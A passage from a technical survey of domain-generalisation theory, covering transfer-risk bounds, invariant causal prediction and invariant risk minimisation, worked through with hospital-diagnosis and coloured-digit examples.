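This follows from the one-line proof, since the transfer risk is at most ρ times the mixture risk, and ERM's expected training error is at most R_Q(f*). No term shrinks only with the number of hospitals, so enough data from a single hospital would be enough. The last term disappears if ERM reaches zero training error, but with a training error of 10% and ρ = 3, it stays at 20 percentage points no matter how many records the hospitals collect.

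That seems too pessimistic if the errors come from unpredictable diagnoses. Under covariate shift, if the class contains a rule that predicts at least as well as any other on every input, the argument applies to the excess risk alone. An excess of 1 point on the mixture then becomes at most 3 points at the new hospital.

Gouk and colleagues point out that deep networks often reach zero training error, but the theorem still gives no useful number for these networks because their Rademacher complexity is too high. Testing the model on held-back patients from the training hospitals avoids this problem and leaves ρ as the only unknown. Theorem 8 gives a lower bound that holds for every algorithm and is the same as the one for ordinary learning from nm examples. This lower bound shrinks at the same rate as ERM's bound when the training error is negligible, but it does not show how the best achievable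 error depends on ρ.

### How much predictors disagree in the new domain

The density ratio considers every group of cases, including groups that no predictor in the class treats differently. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a distance that depends on the class. Take two predictors and compare how often they disagree in the new domain and in the training mixture. Let D be the largest such difference for any pair in the class. (It is half of what the paper calls the divergence.) For every f in the class,

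R(f, T) ≤ R(f, P̄) + D + λ.

The joint error λ is the smallest value of R(h, P̄) + R(h, T) that any single predictor h in the class achieves. The proof compares f with the predictor h* that achieves this minimum. If f is wrong about a new patient, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so R(f, T) is at most R(h*, T) plus the rate at which f and h* disagree in the new domain. That rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate in the mixture. In the mixture, f and h* can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most R(f, P̄) + R(h*, P̄).

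For example, suppose oxygen readings are spread evenly between 90% and 100% at the training hospitals and between 88% and 98% at the fifth hospital. Thresholds of 88% and 90% never disagree about the training patients but disagree about 20% of the new ones. No other pair of thresholds has a larger difference between these two rates, so D is 20%. If some threshold misdiagnoses 1% of patients in each domain, λ is at most 2%. A threshold with a mixture risk of 3% then has an error of at most 3% + 20% + 2% = 25% at the fifth hospital. The density ratio gives no limit here because the pool contains no readings below 90%. However, D is added to the risk instead of multiplying it, so the limit is above 20% even for a predictor that makes no training errors.

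The coloured digits show how the two bounds compare when the relationship between colour and label changes. Colour and label disagree six times as often in the test domain as in training (90% against 15%), so ρ is 6. For the 16 rules that use shape and colour, D is 37.5%. The best joint predictor uses shape and has 25% error in each domain, so λ is 50%.

| Predictor | Error on the training mixture | Limit from the density ratio | Limit from D and λ | Error in the test domain |
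|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 15% | 90% | 102.5% | 90% |
| Shape | 25% | 150% | 112.5% | 25% |

Both bounds are correct, and the density-ratio bound equals the colour rule's actual error. But both bounds are lower for the colour rule, because ρ, D and λ are the same for every predictor and only the error on the mixture differs.

Neither D nor λ can be computed from the training data. Estimating D requires unlabelled records from the new hospital. Ben-David and colleagues show that D can be estimated by training a classifier to tell the two domains' records apart, using a class built from the disagreements between pairs of predictors. For linear rules on 20 laboratory values and 100,000 records from each domain, the allowance for error in this estimate is 0.29 in their theorem, although their proof shows that half of that is enough. Finding the best such classifier is also computationally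 hard. In their sentiment-classification experiments, the distance alone was well above one half, but the bound followed the shape of the true error curve. Vedantam and colleagues found that such distances predict poorly which models will do well on a new domain.

Estimating the joint error λ requires diagnoses from the new hospital, and the example of the adult training hospitals and the children's hospital shows why no choice of class avoids this. If the class contains a rule g and another rule that agrees with g on all adults and disagrees with it on all children, D is 100%. If we remove the second rule, D may become small, but λ is then zero if g is right about children and can be 100% if g is always wrong about them. The records look the same in both cases, so they cannot determine λ without the diagnoses.

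### Mixtures of the training domains

With several training domains, a new domain may resemble a weighted mixture of them more than any one of them or their equal mixture. Ben-David and colleagues give a version of their bound for any fixed weights. But the best weights depend on the new domain, so choosing them also requires records from that domain.

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, try to avoid this. They prove that if no two training domains are further apart than ε, then no two mixtures of them are either. For a new domain at distance γ from its nearest mixture, which has weights π₁, …, πₙ, their bound is

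R(f, T) ≤ π₁R(f, P₁) + … + πₙR(f, Pₙ) + γ + ε + (the difference between the labelling rules).

ε can be estimated from the training data alone. The proposed method trains a network to represent its inputs so that the training domains are hard to tell apart. The last term is zero under covariate shift, and γ is also zero if the new domain is a mixture of the training domains.

But in that case ε is unnecessary. If 60% of the fifth hospital's patients resemble those of the first hospital and 40% resemble those of the second, its risk is exactly 0.6 R(f, P₁) + 0.4 R(f, P₂). Because this formula is already exact, making the hospitals indistinguishable cannot tighten it. Doing so might reduce γ, which matters when the new hospital is not a mixture of the training hospitals, but the training data cannot show whether it does. It can also destroy useful information. For example, a network that represents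 every scan identically makes all distances zero but diagnoses no better than chance.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent bound that omits ε. The risk on the new domain is at most the weighted sum of the training risks plus a multiple of the transport distance from the new domain to the mixture. The bound holds for any weights, but the distance is still unknown until data from the new domain are available.

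Albuquerque and colleagues argue from their result that training data should be diverse, since a larger set of mixtures is more likely to contain the next domain. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea to design a rule that selects training examples that differ greatly from one another. It gave better results than their baseline, particularly with large training sets.

### A fixed distance between all domains

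Gouk and colleagues' Theorem 5 assumes that no two domains are further apart than σ, under a distance that covers every predictor's loss. No predictor's risk can then differ by more than σ between domains. Averaging over the training hospitals gives, for every new domain T,

R(f, T) ≤ R(f, P̄) + σ.

The theorem states this for the transfer risk, but the argument covers each domain separately and doesn't need random sampling. Its high-probability version also avoids the error in their Theorem 2, because σ limits the increase in risk whichever hospitals are chosen. With four training hospitals and σ = 10%, a mixture risk of 5% guarantees a risk of at most 15% at the fifth hospital.

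Theorem 6 gives a lower bound on the excess risk of any algorithm, and so limits how far another algorithm could improve on ERM's guarantee. In the hardest problems it covers, all hospitals have a share 1 − σ of their patients in common, and the remaining share σ varies freely. The bound is the one from Theorem 4, except that σ multiplies the terms for the number of hospitals. With few domains, these terms come to σ/2 − σ/4 = σ/4, compared with σ in ERM's upper bound, although Gouk and colleagues describe the two bounds as close. The proof also seems to be missing a factor of one half, and restoring it reduces σ/4 to σ/8. With σ = 10%, the lower bound therefore does not rule out a method whose guarantee is several percentage points better than ERM's.

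σ is small in two situations. In the first, all hospitals treat the same groups of patients in different proportions. If 30% of patients are elderly at one hospital and 40% at another, and the hospitals are otherwise alike, σ is at most 10%. In the second, no predictor in the class is affected by the change between domains. For example, converting the coloured digits to grey removes the difference between the domains from what the network sees, so σ is zero. This is consistent with the nearly equal training and test accuracy of the networks trained on grey images.

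The second condition must hold for every predictor in the class. Gouk and colleagues stress that a learner cannot get this guarantee by using the training data to find predictors that satisfy the condition. The designer must know beforehand that colour is irrelevant.

### A repeated game inside and outside the mixtures

A learner that encounters new domains one after another can also correct its mistakes. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) models this as a game. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, an adversary then chooses a mixture of a fixed set of domains, and the learner incurs the predictor's risk on that mixture. The learner's regret is its total risk minus the total risk of the best single predictor in hindsight.

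The theorem assumes that each domain's risk is a strongly convex function of the predictor's parameters, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate. Linear regression can satisfy this, but neural networks generally don't. After t rounds, the adversary can force a regret of at least

g² · s_min · ln(t) / (16 s_max²).

Here s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest curvature, and g is the steepest slope that the adversary can force whatever the learner chooses. For two domains with risks β² and (β − 1)², the bound is ln(t)/32, or about 0.2 in total over 1,000 rounds. The regret of ERM on all the domains seen so far also grows like ln(t), so no algorithm can improve on its rate. The regret added by each new round falls like 1/t.

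If one predictor is best in every domain, however, g is zero and the lower bound disappears. The result therefore shows that ERM is hard to beat when domains need different predictors, but it doesn't cover domains that share a best predictor, which is the case the designers of many purpose-built methods hope for.

Rosenfeld and colleagues model extrapolation by letting some weights be negative, down to −α, as long as all the weights add up to 1. The coloured digits fit this model exactly, because giving the 80% domain a weight of 8 and the 90% domain a weight of −7 produces a domain where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. The colour rule's error there is the same weighted sum of its errors on the two domains, 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%.

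The game then becomes much harder. If the adversary can react to each choice, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero. The proof uses a combination of risks that becomes negative, which no real domain could produce if the loss is an error rate or a squared error. If the adversary must fix its sequence in advance, average regret can shrink to zero, but achieving this is NP-hard because subtracting one convex function from another can leave many local minima. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the computational gap between the two games as exponential, which is more than NP-hardness proves.

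Negative weights make the problem moderately harder in terms of data, because the best possible regret grows like √t instead of ln(t). For 10,000 rounds, that is 100 compared with 9, ignoring constants. In each round, a noisy variant of ERM adds a random linear term to the sum of past risks and minimises the result. It reaches the √t rate if it can solve the hard optimisation problem.

These results do not make ERM the right choice for a single unseen domain. In one round with α above ½, the shape rule has the lowest worst-case error on the coloured digits. Its error is 25% for any weights, while the colour rule's can reach (20 + 10α)%. ERM still selects the colour rule. It does well in the game because later rounds reveal the mistake, but a hospital that installs a fixed model has no later rounds. Rosenfeld and colleagues present their game as a supplement to the worst-case view, which they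 consider suitable for safety-critical uses.

### How much variation grows outside the training domains

*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Ye, Xie and colleagues, limits how much a feature's behaviour can change relative to its changes in training, rather than directly limiting the distance to the new domain. A feature's variation is the largest distance between its distributions in any two domains, comparing only examples with the same label. Its informativeness measures how much its distributions differ between labels.

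An expansion function s converts a feature's variation among the training domains into an upper bound on its variation among all domains. It must be increasing, and s(x) must be at least x and tend to zero as x does. In this framework, a problem is learnable if a single expansion function gives a valid bound for every sufficiently informative feature. Uninformative features are exempt because some are stable across the training domains only by accident.

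The coloured digits have the expansion function s(x) = 8x. Among images with the same label, the proportion of green ones differs by 10 percentage points between the training domains and by up to 80 points once the test domain is included. For any feature based on shape and colour, the change in distribution between domains is proportional to the change in how often colour agrees with the label. Shape has zero variation in training, and so in every domain. But if colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in both training domains, its variation in training would also be zero, and no expansion function could bound its variation once the test domain was included.

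Ye and colleagues prove that, for networks with a linear last layer, the worst risk over all domains exceeds the worst training-domain risk by at most a constant times s(V), where V is the largest variation of any weighted combination of the network's features. They also prove a matching lower bound, so the gap reaches this order for some problems.

If the last layer can be any function, the bound is s(V) raised to the power a²/(a + d)², where d is the number of features and a describes how quickly the tails of their distributions decay. With d = 100 and a = 10, an s(V) of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.96, so the bound is practically useless unless a is much larger than d.

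Unlike the earlier distances, V involves only the training domains, so it can be estimated from them. Ye and colleagues recommend selecting models that combine high validation accuracy with low V, and they report that this picks models with higher accuracy on unseen domains than the usual selection rules do. The bounds in the table, by contrast, rank predictors by mixture risk alone. But the function s is unknown because it describes unobserved domains, so the selection rule can be sensible without guaranteeing an error rate.

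### Information and label frequencies

*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* measures the shift by the mutual information I between a case and its domain, which is how much one can learn about the domain from the case. This is zero if all domains are identical. For a fixed predictor with zero-one loss, the probability that its risk on new domains differs from its average risk by at least ε is at most √(I/2)/ε.

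The bound guarantees a difference below 10 points with 95% probability only if I is at most 0.00005. I already reaches about 0.00005 if half of all hospitals have a disease rate of 49.5%, the rest have a rate of 50.5%, and they are otherwise alike. But no predictor's risk can differ by more than one point between these hospitals, so the bound is very loose.

A second bound depends on how much information the learned model retains about each training domain. The paper shows that matching the training gradients of different domains can reduce this information, while matching their representations reduces the shift, and concludes that a method should do both. The analysis still assumes that all domains are sampled at random from one meta-distribution. Its main terms also involve domains that the learner has not seen. The paper uses the training domains' representations as a proxy, so the theory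 motivates the method more than it guarantees the trained model's performance.

Yeom and colleagues separate changes in how common each label is from changes in what examples with that label look like. Suppose a model misses 20% of ill patients and misdiagnoses 5% of healthy ones. If 10% of training patients are ill, its mixture risk is 6.5%. At a hospital where 30% are ill but patients with each diagnosis look the same as before, the ill and healthy shares each change by 20 points. The bound therefore adds 20% × 20% + 20% × 5% = 5 points, which gives a limit of 11.5%. The true error is 9.5%. This part of the bound is useful because a hospital may know its disease rate without having any labelled scans.

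The other part is the transport distance between the old and new features of patients with the same diagnosis, and measuring it requires labelled scans. Yeom and colleagues bound this distance by the sum of a training loss that aligns the domains, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space. But no transport distance can exceed the diameter, so the diameter alone is a better bound. The theorem therefore does not show that reducing the alignment loss reduces this distance, regardless of the method's experimental results.

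### Checking new inputs, and abstaining

If the fifth hospital supplies records without diagnoses, the learner can check part of the assumption. Using those records is no longer domain generalisation in the strict sense, although the pooled model may not need to change.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the model abstain on some patients. They assume that one rule in the class determines every diagnosis, at both the old hospitals and the new one. Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a predictor h by ERM. It then searches the class for another predictor that agrees with h on nearly all the training records but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It rejects every record on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such predictor remains.

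The method works because the true rule is one of the candidates. The true rule agrees with h on nearly all training records, so if h still made many errors on the accepted new records, the search would find it and continue. In the example with adults and children, a rule that differs from h only on children would lead Rejectron to reject the children.

For a class of VC dimension d and N records each from the training patients and the new patients, both the error on accepted new patients and the share of training patients rejected are of order √(d/N), up to logarithms. For linear rules on 20 laboratory values, with N = 100,000, this rate is about 1.4%, ignoring constants. Learning without a shift would achieve d/N, or about 0.02%, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable here.

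The share of new patients rejected has no such limit and may be 100% at a children's hospital. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections can fall unfairly on groups missing from the training data, and advise collecting more diverse data in such cases. The guarantee also weakens quickly if no rule is perfect. If the best rule has an error of 1% in both domains, the combined rate of errors and rejections can be on the order of √0.01, or 10%, whatever algorithm is used.

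*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives a learner that accepts or rejects a new domain, such as a hospital, as a whole. If it accepts, it returns a predictor with guaranteed low error there, and it must accept if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. A simple version compares the moments of the training and new inputs, which are averages such as the mean of each laboratory value and of each product of two values. If these match, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and predicts with its sign.

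Matching moments are enough when each rule in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small. The squared gap is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the gap is about as small at the new hospital as in training, and a polynomial that fits the rule in training fits it there too.

The method makes no assumption about the new inputs, but it requires the training inputs to follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. It can also be slow. For linear rules on d Gaussian inputs with an allowed error of ε, the run time grows like d raised to a power of order log(1/ε) if some rule is perfect, or of order 1/ε² if none is. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends the fast cases of learning with abstention. For rules made of s alternative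 lists of conditions, it reduces the exponent from about √s to log² s. Ignoring constants, this helps only when s is in the thousands, and both run times are then far too long for practical use.

A test that guarantees acceptance only when the two distributions are identical may reject a hospital over a harmless difference. The same work gives a tolerant version, which must accept whenever the two distributions are close.

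If no rule is perfect, the guarantees again include the joint error λ. In the standard definition, the error of an accepted predictor is at most λ plus the best training error plus ε. If the best rule is wrong about 10% of patients everywhere and nothing has changed, this allows an error of 30%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the middle term. The learner looks for a predictor h such that every rule f in the class satisfies

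(share of new patients on whom h and f disagree) ≤ R(f, P̄) + ε.

This condition involves no new diagnoses. Applying it to the best joint predictor shows that h's error at the new hospital is at most λ + ε, or about 20% in the example. Stavropoulos also shows that the class's Rademacher complexity determines how much data the task needs, so large networks are likely to remain a problem.

Klivans and colleagues prove that no such learner can avoid a dependence on λ. In the stamp example, if half of all patients are ill and the stamp is the only input, nobody can infer a hospital's convention from unlabelled scans. Any valid test must therefore accept a fifth hospital that reverses the training hospitals' convention. The rule learned in training then misdiagnoses every patient there, and detecting this requires diagnoses from that hospital.

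## Guarantees from relations that stay the same across domains

Some predictors, such as the rule that uses only shape on the coloured digits, do equally well in domains far from the training ones. A designer who knows that colour is irrelevant can turn the images grey. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a learner to discover this by comparing the training domains. The colour rule has an error of 10% in one training domain and 20% in the other, while the shape rule has an error of 25% in both, so the comparison shows that colour is unreliable.

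If some features of a case have the same relation to the label in every domain of interest, a predictor that uses only these features has the same error rate in every such domain on cases with the same feature values. Its risk in any of these domains is therefore at most its error rate on the feature values where it errs most often, however far the domain is from the training domains. The shape rule has an error rate of 25% on every kind of image, so its risk is at most 25%.

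The risk can still vary across domains. If a lung score gives the wrong diagnosis for 40% of borderline patients and 5% of the others, its error rate is 8.5% at a hospital where a tenth of patients are borderline and 40% at one where all are.

The guarantee requires that some informative features have a stable relation to the label, that the training domains differ enough to reveal which features lack one, and that the stable relation also hold in the new domain.

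### Invariant causal prediction

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned the comparison of domains into a statistical test. They mainly studied linear regression with a numeric label Y and named input variables.

Suppose that Y is lung damage, A is exposure to a pollutant, and B is a blood marker that the damage releases:

Y = A + noise, B = Y + noise,

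where both noise terms have variance 1. Exposure has a variance of 1 at the first hospital and 3 at the second. The table shows the best linear prediction of Y from each set of variables, with its mean squared error in brackets.

| Variables used | First hospital | Second hospital | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2.00) | 0 (4.00) | No |
| A | A (1.00) | A (1.00) | Yes |
| B | 0.67 B (0.67) | 0.80 B (0.80) | No |
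| A and B | (A + B)/2 (0.50) | (A + B)/2 (0.50) | Yes |

Invariant causal prediction tests every set of variables in this way and rejects the sets whose relation to Y differs between domains. It returns only the variables that appear in every accepted set, which here is A. Peters and colleagues propose two versions of the test. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in every domain.

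Let S* be a set of variables whose relation to Y really is the same in all the training domains. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then

Pr[every returned variable belongs to S*] ≥ 95%.

The guarantee holds because the test accepts S* with probability at least 95%, and whenever it does, every variable common to all accepted sets must be in S*. The 95% bound does not depend on the number of sets, which exceeds a million with 20 variables.

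This guarantee rules out false discoveries but not missed ones. With data from only one hospital, there is no second domain to compare, so the test accepts the empty set and the procedure returns no variables. On the coloured digits, both labels are about equally common in each training domain, so the test would again accept the empty set and the procedure would return nothing.

### Direct causes and worst-case risk

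A direct cause of Y, or causal parent, is a variable in the equation that determines Y. An intervention changes how a variable arises, as when a new machine alters the marker readings. If hospitals differ only by interventions on variables other than Y, the equation for Y stays the same. Peters and colleagues show that the direct causes then form a valid set S*, even if the researcher does not know which variables changed. The argument fails if a hospital changes how Y arises, or if an unobserved factor affects both Y and its causes.

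With unlimited data, the procedure finds all the direct causes of Y in several kinds of linear Gaussian model. One sufficient condition is that, for each variable other than Y, some domain changes that variable alone. Two domains can also be enough if the second disturbs all of these variables at once, each by its own random amount.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that predicting from invariant features minimises the worst-case risk under squared error. The proof assumes that the unpredictable part of Y has the same variance in every domain, and that in at least one possible domain the other inputs add no information. In the example, this domain could be a hospital whose marker machine prints random numbers. No predictor can have an error below 1 at that hospital, so none can have a worst-case error below 1. Predicting Y from A alone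 has an error of exactly 1 at every hospital, so it achieves the minimum.

The average of A and B has an error of 0.5 at the two training hospitals. If the machine at the fifth hospital reads 10 units too high, the average's error there is 25.5, and this error grows without limit as the fault gets larger. The rule that uses only A avoids this problem but has twice the error wherever the machine works. It is therefore better for minimising worst-case risk, but may have a higher average risk.

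The coverage guarantee alone does not bound the risk. Suppose smoking also causes lung damage and the procedure finds only the pollutant. If smoking is more common at the fifth hospital, predictions based only on the pollutant will underestimate the damage there.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of variables makes little sense for images, because no single pixel causes a label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead learns features Φ(x) and a classifier w that predicts from them. It minimises

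R(w∘Φ, P₁) + … + R(w∘Φ, Pₙ),

subject to the condition that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in each training domain separately. This is a two-level problem, because checking the condition for a given Φ requires a separate minimisation in every domain.

On the coloured digits, features that include colour fail the condition, because the best prediction for a green image has 90% confidence in one domain and 80% in the other. Shape passes, because the best prediction from it has 75% confidence in both. A constant feature also passes, but its error is about 50%, so IRM selects shape. Using error to choose among the features that pass is an advantage over invariant causal prediction, which returns only the variables common to all accepted sets.

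Solving the two-level problem exactly is impractical for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty, in a version called IRMv1, that checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would lower the risk in some domain:

R(f, P₁) + … + R(f, Pₙ) + λ (g₁² + … + gₙ²).

Here gᵢ is the derivative of R(w·f, Pᵢ) with respect to w at w = 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. When gᵢ is zero, the outputs of f already have the right scale for domain i.

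With labels coded as +1 and −1 and half the squared error as the loss, a colour predictor with outputs of ±0.7 has slopes of −0.07 and +0.07 in the two domains. The signs differ because larger outputs would lower the loss in the first domain and smaller outputs would lower it in the second. A shape predictor with outputs of ±0.5 has slopes of zero in both. The colour predictor's losses in the two domains add up to 0.51 and the shape predictor's to 0.75. The colour predictor's squared slopes add up to only about 0.01, so λ must exceed about 25 for the shape predictor to have the lower penalised loss.

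Arjovsky and colleagues report that IRM networks reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain and ERM networks 17.1%. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that IRM's hyperparameters were chosen using accuracy in the test domain, which gave IRM a large advantage. When they drew hyperparameters at random, IRM still usually had a much lower test loss than ERM. But when they picked the model with the best training objective, its test loss was higher than that of a model that always answers zero.

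### How many domains the linear case needs

The main theorem in the original IRM paper concerns linear regression. The label depends linearly on hidden stable variables, and the d observed inputs are a linear mixture of these and other variables whose relation to the label may change. Suppose that Φ keeps r dimensions of the input. If the number of training domains exceeds

d − r + d/r

and the domains are varied enough, then any Φ that passes the invariance condition in training also passes it in every other domain of this kind. For 20 laboratory values, this means more than 12 hospitals if Φ keeps ten dimensions and more than 39 if it keeps one.

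The variety requirement, called linear general position, is that the domains' correlations must differ in enough independent ways. Random subsets of one hospital's records would not count as separate domains, because their distributions are identical.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper threshold for classification with Gaussian features and unlimited data. If there are more training domains than spurious features, linear IRM finds the best invariant predictor, apart from degenerate cases. Otherwise, if the spurious features' averages are linearly independent across domains, IRM selects a predictor that uses spurious features, because some such predictor satisfies IRM's condition and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

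This can happen with just two hospitals and two spurious features. Suppose that a lung score averages +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones at both hospitals. The two spurious features average 3 and 1 for ill patients at the first hospital, and 1 and 3 at the second. For healthy patients, these averages have the opposite sign. All three measurements vary independently around their averages with variance 1.

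Each spurious measurement is more informative at one hospital than at the other, but their sum averages 4 for ill patients at both, so the sum looks invariant. The best rule based on the lung score and the sum has an error of 0.13% at both hospitals, compared with 16% for the lung score alone. At a new hospital where the spurious averages for ill patients are −3 and −1, this rule misdiagnoses 99% of patients. A third training hospital where both averages are 3 would show that the sum is not invariant, because it would average 6 there.

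The same reasoning applies with more features. A combination of features that looks alike in every training domain must satisfy one equation per domain, with one unknown per spurious feature. A solution exists until the domains outnumber the spurious features. An image may have thousands of spurious features, so ruling out such combinations would require thousands of domains.

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem was pessimistic and that two domains often suffice in practice. Two are enough for the coloured digits, because the digits have only one spurious feature.

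### Networks that are invariant only on the training data

A flexible network can satisfy the condition in training without having learned an invariant rule. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features in a region close to the training domains' typical inputs and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 spurious features and one choice of how close an input must be, only about four in a million training examples fall outside this region, so the IRM penalty is tiny. In a domain far enough from the training domains, nearly every input falls outside it, and the predictor makes the same mistakes as ERM.

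As with the adults and children, training data cannot constrain a flexible predictor in regions that contain no data. More domains help only if they nearly cover the space of possible domains, and pooled training might then do well too. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ERM in this setting. Their theorem shows that the IRM objective permits such a predictor, but doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. The construction also relies on training domains that leave most of the input space empty, unlike those of the coloured digits.

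In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that, in a simple setting, a learning rule that fits the training data perfectly, even with a tiny margin, cannot satisfy the invariance property. They also give an algorithm that provably learns an invariant classifier in the same setting by avoiding a perfect fit.

The IRM penalty has no effect on a network that reproduces every training label. Such a network has zero loss in each training domain, and rescaling its outputs cannot lower that loss, so the slope of each domain's loss with respect to the output scale is zero whatever features the network uses. Perfect fitting removes the differences between domains that invariance methods rely on, even though it can be harmless on the training distribution.

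### Where the practical penalty goes wrong

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data and only two yes-or-no features. They reduce the coloured digits to one bit for shape and one for colour. In their example, shape predicts the wrong label 10% of the time in every domain, and colour predicts the wrong label 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other.

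Let a be the predictor's output when shape and colour both indicate +1, and b its output when shape indicates +1 but colour indicates −1. Reversing both features reverses the sign of the output. With squared error, the slopes are zero in every domain of this family if a = b = 0.8, which is the shape predictor. They are also zero in every domain if a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, although this predictor depends on colour. As colour becomes more or less reliable, the changes in the two terms of this predictor's slope cancel exactly.

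The colour-dependent predictor has a lower training loss, so IRM with the strictest possible penalty selects it. The table shows the losses. In the test domain, colour again indicates the wrong label 90% of the time.

| Predictor | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

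More training domains do not help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them. The full two-level version of IRM selects the shape predictor here, so the failure comes from checking only a common scale.

The failure is less severe than it looks from the losses, because the three predictors differ only in confidence. They all give the same yes-or-no answers, with an error rate of 10% in every domain. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a matching version of the coloured digits, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss. IRM's disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

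Sampling error adds to the problem, because even an invariant feature will have slightly different observed reliability in two finite samples. A strict condition may therefore reject every predictor except the constant one. In one calculation by Kamath and colleagues, changing the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point made the strict version of IRM return zero for every input. A weaker penalty allows such differences, but also allows some reliance on colour.

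### Repairs

Some repairs change what has to stay the same. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a method, MRI, that requires the predictor's average output for each label to match across domains. In the two-bit example, if colour is wrong with probability β, the average output for label +1 is

a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

This stays constant as β changes only if a = b, so the requirement rules out the predictor that caused IRM to fail. On two coloured-digits tasks, the better version of MRI had test losses of 0.64 and 0.29, compared with 1.44 and 0.73 for ERM. The oracle, a reference model, had losses of 0.58 and 0.24. IRM trained with the standard penalty had a loss of 0.69 on both tasks, the same as a predictor that always gives each label a probability of 50%.

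MRI's requirement can also rule out a good feature. If ill patients at one hospital have more advanced disease, their average lung score will be higher there, even though a given score means the same thing at every hospital.

Another repair to IRM addresses spurious features that satisfy the invariance condition. If the lungs determine every diagnosis, a predictor that uses both the lungs and the stamp can be perfect in every training domain, so IRM does not rule out using the stamp. In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues combined IRM with an information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information that the features carry. This penalty favours a predictor that uses only the lungs, because the stamp adds information without lowering the error. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) adds a related criterion to IRM.

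These penalties need training domains that show the stamp alone to be an unreliable predictor. If the stamp matches the diagnosis at every training hospital, it predicts perfectly and has only two values, so a penalty on information favours a model that uses the stamp over one that uses the lungs.

In the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a learner can also identify the spurious directions directly, using invariant-feature subspace recovery, which Wang, Si and colleagues proposed in 2022. The average features of ill patients differ between hospitals only in spurious directions, so the learner can find these directions by comparing the averages and then remove them. In the example with three measurements, a learner with data from two hospitals can detect only that the difference between the spurious measurements is unreliable, so their sum remains after the removal. With data from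 the third hospital, it can detect that the sum is unreliable too.

If the spread of the spurious features also varies between hospitals, two hospitals can be enough. Comparing the features' covariances then reveals every direction whose spread has changed, much as disturbing all variables at once helps invariant causal prediction. But this result relies on the Gaussian model with linearly mixed features, and it does not imply that two hospitals are enough for a network that mixes the features in an unknown nonlinear way.

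### When pooled training finds the same predictor

Looking for invariance brings no benefit if pooled training already finds the right rule. Ahuja and colleagues compare how much data pooled training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) need. Under covariate shift, both converge to the common rule if the finite class of predictors contains it. For a million predictors and 95% confidence, the sufficient sample size is only about 4% larger for IRM than for pooled training, as long as the tolerance on IRM's penalty is not too strict.

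The approaches differ when some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. ERM then keeps using those inputs however many records it has. For linear models with sufficiently varied domains, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within a squared distance ε of the ideal weights once the number of records exceeds

16 L⁴ ln(2|F|/δ) / ε²,

where L limits how steeply the loss can change when the outputs are rescaled. If L is 1, getting within a distance of 0.1 for a million predictors takes about 2.8 million records. The theorem extends to polynomial rules, but the required number of domains then grows like dᵖ for d inputs and degree p, which is of order 400 for 20 laboratory values and degree 2.

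Results on four versions of the coloured digits matched this division. IRM and ERM performed similarly under covariate shift, and IRM had lower test error in the other three. In the version where colour and label share a hidden cause, however, IRM's error was 45%, which is little better than guessing, and ERM's was 70%.

The covariate-shift result may help to explain why ERM does well on photographs, because the best pooled predictor is also the invariant one if people label photographs consistently. But the theorem assumes that every domain can produce every input and that the hypothesis class contains the common rule. These assumptions are strong when the new domain consists of sketches.

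### Do larger differences between training domains make ERM invariant?

Zheng and Teng explain ERM's success differently, arguing that its solutions approach invariant prediction when the training domains differ strongly. In one of their results, ERM finds the invariant linear rule if the inputs include all the causes of the label and nothing else disturbs this relation. This setting is close to covariate shift, and the result doesn't require the domains to differ.

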